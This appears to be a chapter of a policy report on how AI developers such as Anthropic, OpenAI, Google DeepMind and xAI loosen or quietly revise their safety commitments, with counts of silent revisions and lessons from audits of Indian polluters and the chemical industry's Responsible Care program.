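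Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires outside review in only two cases. Anthropic must arrange a review whenever the trust asks for one, though that review can stay private. It must also arrange one if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk, but Anthropic's own leaders or the trust decide whether both conditions are met. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. A much less capable model could presumably still do serious harm.

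The same definition governs delay. Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations:

1. It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

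Neither promise covers a close race against one careless rival, which is the situation people worry about most. The first never requires Anthropic to give up more than its lead. The second matches how a firm would behave in an assurance game, but it depends on strong evidence about every competitor, so one secretive competitor would be enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

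Later revisions have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July, it began to require public disclosure of every redaction, but it now promises fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees rather than all regular staff. It also clarified that the threshold for automated research isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The changelog describes all of these changes, so Anthropic disclosed them much more fully than Google or OpenAI disclosed theirs.

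### The debate over version 3

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but ambiguous evidence couldn't persuade them.

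The other reasons were that the US government had turned against regulation, and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had judged that RAND's own top standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

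Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. He told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that promises by one company made little sense while its competitors raced ahead. He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. He mainly argues that a rigid promise can make it harder to do the right thing if the people who made it misjudged the future. He thinks a promise works best when it sets an ambitious but achievable target. The ASL-3 goal of stopping people from tricking models into helping with weapons was such a target, and it got many teams to cooperate on work that might otherwise have stalled. But the next level would have required protection against state-backed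 attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought that models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without a pause that might last years.

He also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could force a ruinous pause, so people were under enormous pressure not to reach that conclusion. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but he felt the pressure himself. This is a serious argument, because a test is less reliable when its result could shut down the company that runs it. It is also a reason to have someone else run the test, which version 3 mostly doesn't do.

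Karnofsky seems to disagree with the policy about the kind of race Anthropic is in. The policy cites a "collective action problem", which suggests all the companies would be better off if they slowed down together. Karnofsky doubts this because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors may never take effect.

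Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI but giving their own views, began as critics and ended as cautious supporters. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exit when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the third, because using the exit would tempt Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the risk even if that wasn't true. They were also less troubled than others because they had never thought a pause likely. They still had several objections:

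- Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since a report that admits the danger won't cause the outcry that a broken promise would.
- Other companies may weaken their own frameworks and cite Anthropic, without adding any new reporting.
- Anthropic grades its own work, and it could have promised more at little cost, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

The harshest critics say a company shouldn't drop a promise just because it has become difficult to keep. They argue that a commitment is only useful when the company would rather not keep it, so a promise withdrawn as that situation approaches was never a commitment. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the company withdrew the promise publicly and had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But Williams and Freund note that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic didn't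 correct them. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

The timing supports the critics. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported in its policy log that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that its judgments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3 then removed that threshold. By then, Anthropic had already gained many of the benefits of its promise. It says the policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months and helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is close to what the theory of time inconsistency predicts, except that the people who relied on the promise can hardly have expected Anthropic to drop it.

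The four questions from the start give a mixed verdict on Anthropic and a clearer one on the other two companies.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Google, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions set in advance | None | None | An exit if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards; not used |
| New safety evidence | None published | None published | Evidence that thresholds are hard to measure and some safeguards hard to build |
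| Disclosure | The company's account left out the ban | The company's account left out the bans | Announced and explained, with a few gaps |
| Reversibility | Wording easy to restore; military reliance isn't | Same | Wording easy to restore; stolen weights can't be recalled |

Anthropic has real evidence that the old promise was hard to keep, but not that training dangerous models without the old safeguards is safe. The company rewrote the policy without meeting its own condition for loosening it. In version 3.4, it concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others push ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". By the definitions used here, dropping the promise to pause was erosion, though Anthropic did it openly and left its existing safeguards in place. The gaps in disclosure are small by comparison. For example, Williams and Freund found no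 explanation for the removal of nuclear and radiological risks.

The new goals have had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of them in October, three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty program. This was a research problem the company might have failed to solve. Other goals were easier, such as launching some ambitious security projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Anthropic chooses the goals and decides whether it has met them.

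### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that the policy doesn't seem to have required. News reports differ on what the company put off. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company would wait six more weeks before a public release and limit employees' use of the model in the meantime. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its safeguards against misuse weren't yet good enough. He said that no accident had forced the decision and that the delay could continue if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress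 by January.

This supports Karnofsky's case that a company with a flexible policy can still hold back. It fits less well with Kaplan's argument. In June, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, as The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported. Yet Anthropic was able to pause briefly, and its newly listed shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. But six weeks is much shorter than the years that Karnofsky feared. Because no rule required the delay, Anthropic alone decides when its progress is satisfactory.

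Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of how much further a company will go if its competitors must do the same. He wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants the government to be able to slow it down. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that Anthropic's own reasoning required it to push harder for regulation.

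In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed legislation but thinks that even the best practices Anthropic wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate". He writes that the company sometimes does the right thing when that is against its interests, and sometimes doesn't.

### Pledges that have lasted

In October 2022, six robotics companies published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Each promised not to arm its robots or help others to do so, to review customers' planned uses "when possible", and to look into technical features that would make the robots harder to arm. They added that they did not object to the existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

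None of the six seems to have publicly withdrawn the pledge. Boston Dynamics has done the most to back it up. Its terms of sale forbid customers from arming its robots, and it supported a Massachusetts bill that would make doing so illegal, with exceptions for the military. It is unusual for a company to ask for a law that enforces its own promise, and this one would also bind its competitors.

The pledge has done less to keep weapons off the robots. In 2023, US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher mounted on a Unitree robot dog. The following year, the Chinese military displayed robot dogs carrying rifles during an exercise in Cambodia. They looked like Unitree's, though the company has said it doesn't sell to the military. Even a maker that keeps its pledge can't control what people do to its robots if anyone can buy and modify them. Ownership can also change. Two months after the letter,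 a robotics company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, bought the commercial arm of Open Robotics, and it isn't clear whether the pledge still covers that business.

The letter may have lasted because most of the signers probably had more to lose from frightening their customers than to gain from selling to armies. They sell mainly to factories, warehouses and researchers, and they argued in the letter that armed robots would damage public trust in all such machines. Another American maker, Ghost Robotics, didn't sign, and other companies have mounted rifles on its robot dogs. The signers didn't follow it into that market, as they should have if they had been in a prisoner's dilemma. A large military offer to one of them would test whether the pledge holds.

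Microsoft's promise about facial recognition had a clearer condition. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it said it wouldn't sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights. Congress hasn't passed one. Nearly four years later, Microsoft extended the restriction to its service for using OpenAI's models. The condition probably helps the promise hold, since anyone can see whether Congress has passed a law. But police sales were a small part of Microsoft's business, so this promise also cost it little revenue.

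Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were more burdensome, because they took work from many teams and the classifiers sometimes block legitimate customers. Anthropic still judged the burden reasonable, and version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy still commits it to protections at least as strong.

### Competition, customers, government and staff

Google blamed competition for its change, and its competitors had moved first. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, and that November Meta opened its models to the US military and its contractors. This order fits an assurance game, but it also fits a company that already wanted the work and found it easier to take after others had. Anthropic acted on what it expected competitors to do, since by its own account the situation it feared hadn't happened.

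Ordinary customers don't seem to have asked for any of the three reversals. For Google and OpenAI, the customer that mattered was the government, so customer pressure is hard to separate from government pressure. Google changed its principles about two weeks after Donald Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. Google may have seen where policy was going and made the change without the Pentagon asking. In Anthropic's case, the government mattered mostly because it failed to regulate. Anthropic released its rewrite in the same week that the Pentagon was pressing it to drop limits on military use, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite long before.

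Google's staff had more influence in 2018 than they have had since. Their protests ended the company's part in Maven and led to its list of principles. In June 2026, a Google director resigned over the new Pentagon contracts and accused management of having lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). By October, two researchers had also left, and the BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to leave. Google doesn't appear to have changed course. It had already become less tolerant of protest by 2024, when it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. Giving in also cost Google much less in 2018, because its share of Maven was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first.

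Nolan reported that an Anthropic employee led the effort to loosen the policy, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Amodei still considers recruitment one of the strongest pressures on AI companies to behave well. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. Recruitment gives a company a reason to make a promise, but less reason to keep it once the people the promise attracted have joined.

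## Studies that track company commitments over time

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made news when they withdrew pledges. Smaller edits to safety frameworks rarely make news, so the well-known cases can't show how often companies loosen their commitments or how often they admit it. In September 2026, Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to count both.

### How to count a silent revision

Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks issued by the twelve companies that released one after the Seoul summit. Zhu also collected the companies' own accounts of what had changed in each version, such as changelogs, announcements or marked-up copies. Five of the companies had published only one version, so the comparison covers twelve pairs of successive versions from the other seven.

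Zhu counted each statement of what the company does, will do or may do as a commitment. For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu checked whether the later version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or whether the company had moved it to another document or a list of nonbinding recommendations. A commitment that became stricter in one respect and looser in another counted as weakened. Zhu then searched the later version for new commitments. The full comparison produced 710 entries, and an AI model did the initial coding for most of them.

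The next step was to check each material change against the company's account. Zhu coded a change as announced if the account alone revealed it and its direction. If it gave only the general topic, the change was partially announced. If it didn't mention even the topic, the change was silent. With A, P and S as the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, the silent revision rate has two readings:

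strict rate = (P + S) / (A + P + S)

lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its framework, whose beta version from December 2023 contained 41 commitments. It left 9 of them materially unchanged, strengthened 2, and weakened, removed or relocated 30. It also added 10, which makes 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of these, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 57 percent (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes OpenAI did not announce at all, is 24 percent (10 of 42).

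One of the ten silent changes added a footnote that exempts most models OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from an existing model below the "High" danger level, unless there is reason to think they have become much more capable. Another removed a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The new version says only that OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants it.

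### More loosening than tightening

Across the twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75 percent.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
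| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
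| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

Three revisions were exceptions to the pattern and strengthened more commitments than they weakened: Google DeepMind's latest, Meta's, and a small one by xAI.

The 75 percent figure also excludes 173 additions, nearly half of which come from Meta's revision and Anthropic's version 3.0. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of changes that loosened something would fall to 48 percent. That figure is probably too low, because some additions only describe what a company may do. Additions also don't necessarily make up for what a company removes. Meta added 57 commitments in the same revision that dropped its rule against releasing any model it rates as "high" risk. It may now release such a model if it has strong evidence that its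 safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Meta stated this change plainly in its changelog.

For the eight revisions that came with an account, 64 percent of material changes were silent under the strict reading and 30 percent under the lenient one. These rates exclude xAI, which never published an account. Counting all 88 of its changes as silent would raise the rates to 71 and 43 percent.

On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, a gap that could easily be chance. So companies left out both kinds of change about equally often, but described the weakenings more vaguely. Zhu thinks the gap on the strict reading fits decoupling, in which companies adopt rules for display, but doesn't infer any intent to conceal. The gap seems to be weak evidence for decoupling, since the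 people who write a changelog may simply find improvements easier to describe.

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its pause promise but didn't mention that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. For five other revisions, Anthropic published a redline, which shows every edit without indicating which ones matter. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that the redline marked all five material changes, but someone who read only the accompanying prose would have missed two of them on the strict reading.

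Companies can also edit a framework without changing its version number. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework with an altered text under the same version number. Because of one deletion, the framework no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones.

### Changes in wording

The clause that drew the most attention, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

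Zhu counts this as an announced weakening, but a reader of the changelog could easily miss that the safeguards might get weaker. There, OpenAI says it will "clarify our focus on marginal risk" and describes an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards". OpenAI was more direct in its announcement, where it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements."

The clause sets conditions in advance, as a good if-then commitment should. It also fits an assurance game, because it applies only after a rival has moved. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and the minimum it must maintain depends on its least careful rival. If that rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would be more protective. The condition about overall risk may add little, because another developer's reckless release would already have raised the level of risk to which OpenAI compares its own contribution.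 Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time, along with other changes.

Google DeepMind's version 3.0 made one threshold harder to apply. The earlier text covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new text says "has been used" and "from historical rates". This drops the 2x example and the baseline years, and, read literally, means a model crosses the threshold only after someone has used it to speed up research. Google DeepMind's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu coded the change as partially announced.

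Anthropic began to soften its pause promise in October 2024, 16 months before openly dropping it. It no longer promised to pause whenever a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. Instead, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", possibly with simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. Version 2.2 still required a pause in training if security wasn't ready.

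### How far to trust the counts

A Claude model did most of the initial coding of the changes. Zhu, the only human coder, then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the others. Further runs of Claude tested the results, and Zhu re-examined every entry on which they disagreed. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

The models agreed closely on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but much less on whether a company had announced them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667. The re-examination cut the lenient rate from 53 percent to 30, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64, so the lenient figure depends heavily on how specific an account must be before it counts as naming a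 topic. The finding that most changes loosened something is better supported.

The rates also depend on the size of the unit counted. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent. Without a comparison to other industries, these figures also don't show whether AI companies revise their policies less openly than banks or airlines do.

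A larger problem is that every material change counts the same. Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. That counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's removal of a commitment to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. A framework can also improve as a whole while most of its individual promises get weaker. OpenAI loosened 30 of the 32 existing commitments it changed, yet AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better", though still "totally inadequate". It praised the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together, and the attention to misaligned models inside the company.

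### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much the frameworks promised. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the same twelve developers from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept. A definite commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

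| Developer | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third, and SaferAI had helped write its framework. Low scores are expected because the standard is deliberately demanding. But a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, which suggests that companies could promise considerably more than they do.

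A score measures one text at one moment, so a low score isn't evidence of erosion, but it helps explain why erosion is hard to prove. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. If a company never says how much risk it will accept, nobody can show that it later accepted more. Stelling and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic tied some of their limits to what competitors' models could do or how well competitors protected them. If one company became less strict, the limits of others could therefore loosen without any change to the written commitments.

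Two companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, and both weakened commitments without a clear explanation. xAI's February 2025 draft promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind's framework had said that a model's safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing. The company changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary" and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function".

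Stelling and colleagues don't conclude that either company became less careful. A company might simplify its public text while tightening its internal rules, and outsiders couldn't tell unless the company explained the changes. Stelling and colleagues' findings agree with Zhu's counts for the same revisions, but the two studies aren't fully independent, because Zhu used some of the Stelling team's examples to calibrate the coding.

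### Promises to the White House

Companies can also neglect a promise without rewriting it. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

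The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording. A company earned a point for each item that its own public documents showed it had done. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 75.6 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, and the other eleven scored between 37 and 67. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven scoring zero. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none of the rest got more than two of the three points. The highest average, 92 percent, was for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but companies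 that made neither got those points automatically.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. This roughly fits the idea that companies keep the promises that suit their business, though two items out of 30 are weak evidence.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The researchers gave some points generously. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had no earlier scores for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the promises had changed what companies did,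 or whether companies tried harder in 2023 than in 2024.

### From changed text to erosion

Comparisons of documents are best at answering the disclosure question, one of the four that help separate erosion from recalibration. They can also show whether a company set conditions in advance for loosening its commitments, since these should be in the text. They usually can't show whether the company had new safety evidence or whether its staff behaved differently afterwards. The 75 percent figure therefore isn't a rate of erosion, because some of the 230 changes may have been sensible corrections, and practice can drift while the text stays the same.

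A change in wording is more informative when its date can be compared with those of other events. xAI's February 2025 draft had specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. xAI released it without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, despite a commitment to share its evaluation results. In August, xAI published its final framework without those thresholds and did not explain the change. The thresholds were only in a draft, and xAI may have had a good reason to drop them. Still, removing a threshold a month after releasing a model that exceeds it is what the theory of time inconsistency predicts.

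OpenAI's framework has reached a similar point. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, the level at which it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra system might have reached that level for cyberattacks and that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Comparing the old and new texts can't show whether OpenAI kept its promise, because that depends on whether it had specified those safeguards before it resumed development.

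## Audits and self-regulation in other industries

A company usually chooses who checks whether it keeps its promises. Older industries have decades of experience with this. Some also leave physical evidence, such as chemicals in smoke and wastewater, so researchers can compare an auditor's report with what a factory released.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. To deter cheating, the rules required the state to recertify each audit team every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and allowed the state to decertify auditors who filed false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. Proper measurements at a typical textile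 plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, most of them textile plants. A random draw put about half of the factories into a new system for two years, and the rest stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

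1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

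Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked some factories in the old system, whose auditors didn't know their readings might be verified. Those auditors had reported that 73 percent of factories were just under the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke (75 to 100 percent of it). The engineers found only 19 percent in that range. They found 59 percent over the limit, compared with the auditors' 7 percent. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent.

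Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them than at those that had hired them. So the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. A factory that exceeded the limit more than tenfold faced a closure warning or lost its utilities over 70 percent of the time, while one that exceeded it by less than half faced such measures less than 10 percent of the time. In terms of the earlier inequality, the new audits raised the chance of detection for every factory, but only those that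 also faced a large penalty cut their pollution much.

Factories were randomly assigned to the new system, which makes the comparison unusually trustworthy. The comparison can't show which of the four parts mattered most, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. A few extreme readings account for part of the fall in pollution, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the new system's costs at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300.

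### Promises without penalties in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Five years later, the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify emissions levels. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress in a yearly report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association never expelled a member for ignoring the codes, although it had the power to do so.

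King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 US factories reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of its size in the same line of business. Members had higher emissions than comparable companies when the program began, although they may simply have reported them more carefully. Members then improved more slowly than nonmembers, but because the industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, a member could still truthfully advertise its progress.

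Responsible Care may not have caused this difference, because companies chose whether to join. The comparison makes the program look worse than it was if companies that struggled to cut pollution joined to get help, and better if companies that already planned to clean up joined to get credit for it. King and Lenox tried to address this problem with a second analysis, which in effect compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. This removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, but it relies on the few that joined or left after 1990. It found no significant effect in either direction.

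In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead looked for reasons to join the program that had nothing to do with the plant whose pollution they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the program. Because the pressure in New Jersey shouldn't otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana, it works a little like a random draw. Economists call a factor like this an instrumental variable.

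"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average, relative to equivalent plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of cuts. The estimate would be biased if companies used what they learned at one plant to clean up another. But that would probably make the program look better than it was, so it can't easily explain the estimated increase.

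King and Lenox suggest that a shared code for reducing pollution makes careful and careless companies look alike. It also gives members some protection after an accident, because they can say they were following accepted practice. If activists and regulators then leave members alone, a voluntary code can lead to more pollution than having no code.

The program may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites research that found fewer accidents among members than nonmembers between 1988 and 2001, but its own estimates for 1995 to 2010 show no significant benefit. A company has a stronger interest in keeping a promise to prevent explosions than one to reduce pollution, because an explosion destroys its own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other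 people.

### What outside certification changed

In 2002, the association decided to require outside certification. Accredited auditors began visiting members' headquarters and plants in 2005. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Researchers could then test whether the association's self-regulation needed an outside check to work.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They measured how much members' emissions changed after 2005 and subtracted the change at nonmembers' plants. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between the two groups and trends that affect the whole industry, but it assumes that the groups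 would otherwise have changed at the same pace. Because companies chose whether to belong, the researchers also used instrumental variables. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same method on 1,136 facilities, with a similar adjustment for self-selection, and found no detectable effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Certification may have had some effect, but a large one should have been detectable.

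The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a draft of the emissions study, explains that the certificate showed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. Certification didn't require any particular level of emissions, so a plant with high emissions could pass if its paperwork was good. The program also had less to add by 2002, when laws and regulations covered 75 percent of its requirements for members, up from 13 percent in 1988.

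Certifying a management system can be useful, however. The same draft describes research on ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the association modeled its certificate. The two most systematic comparisons found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. But companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, so it may appeal most to those that already intend to improve.

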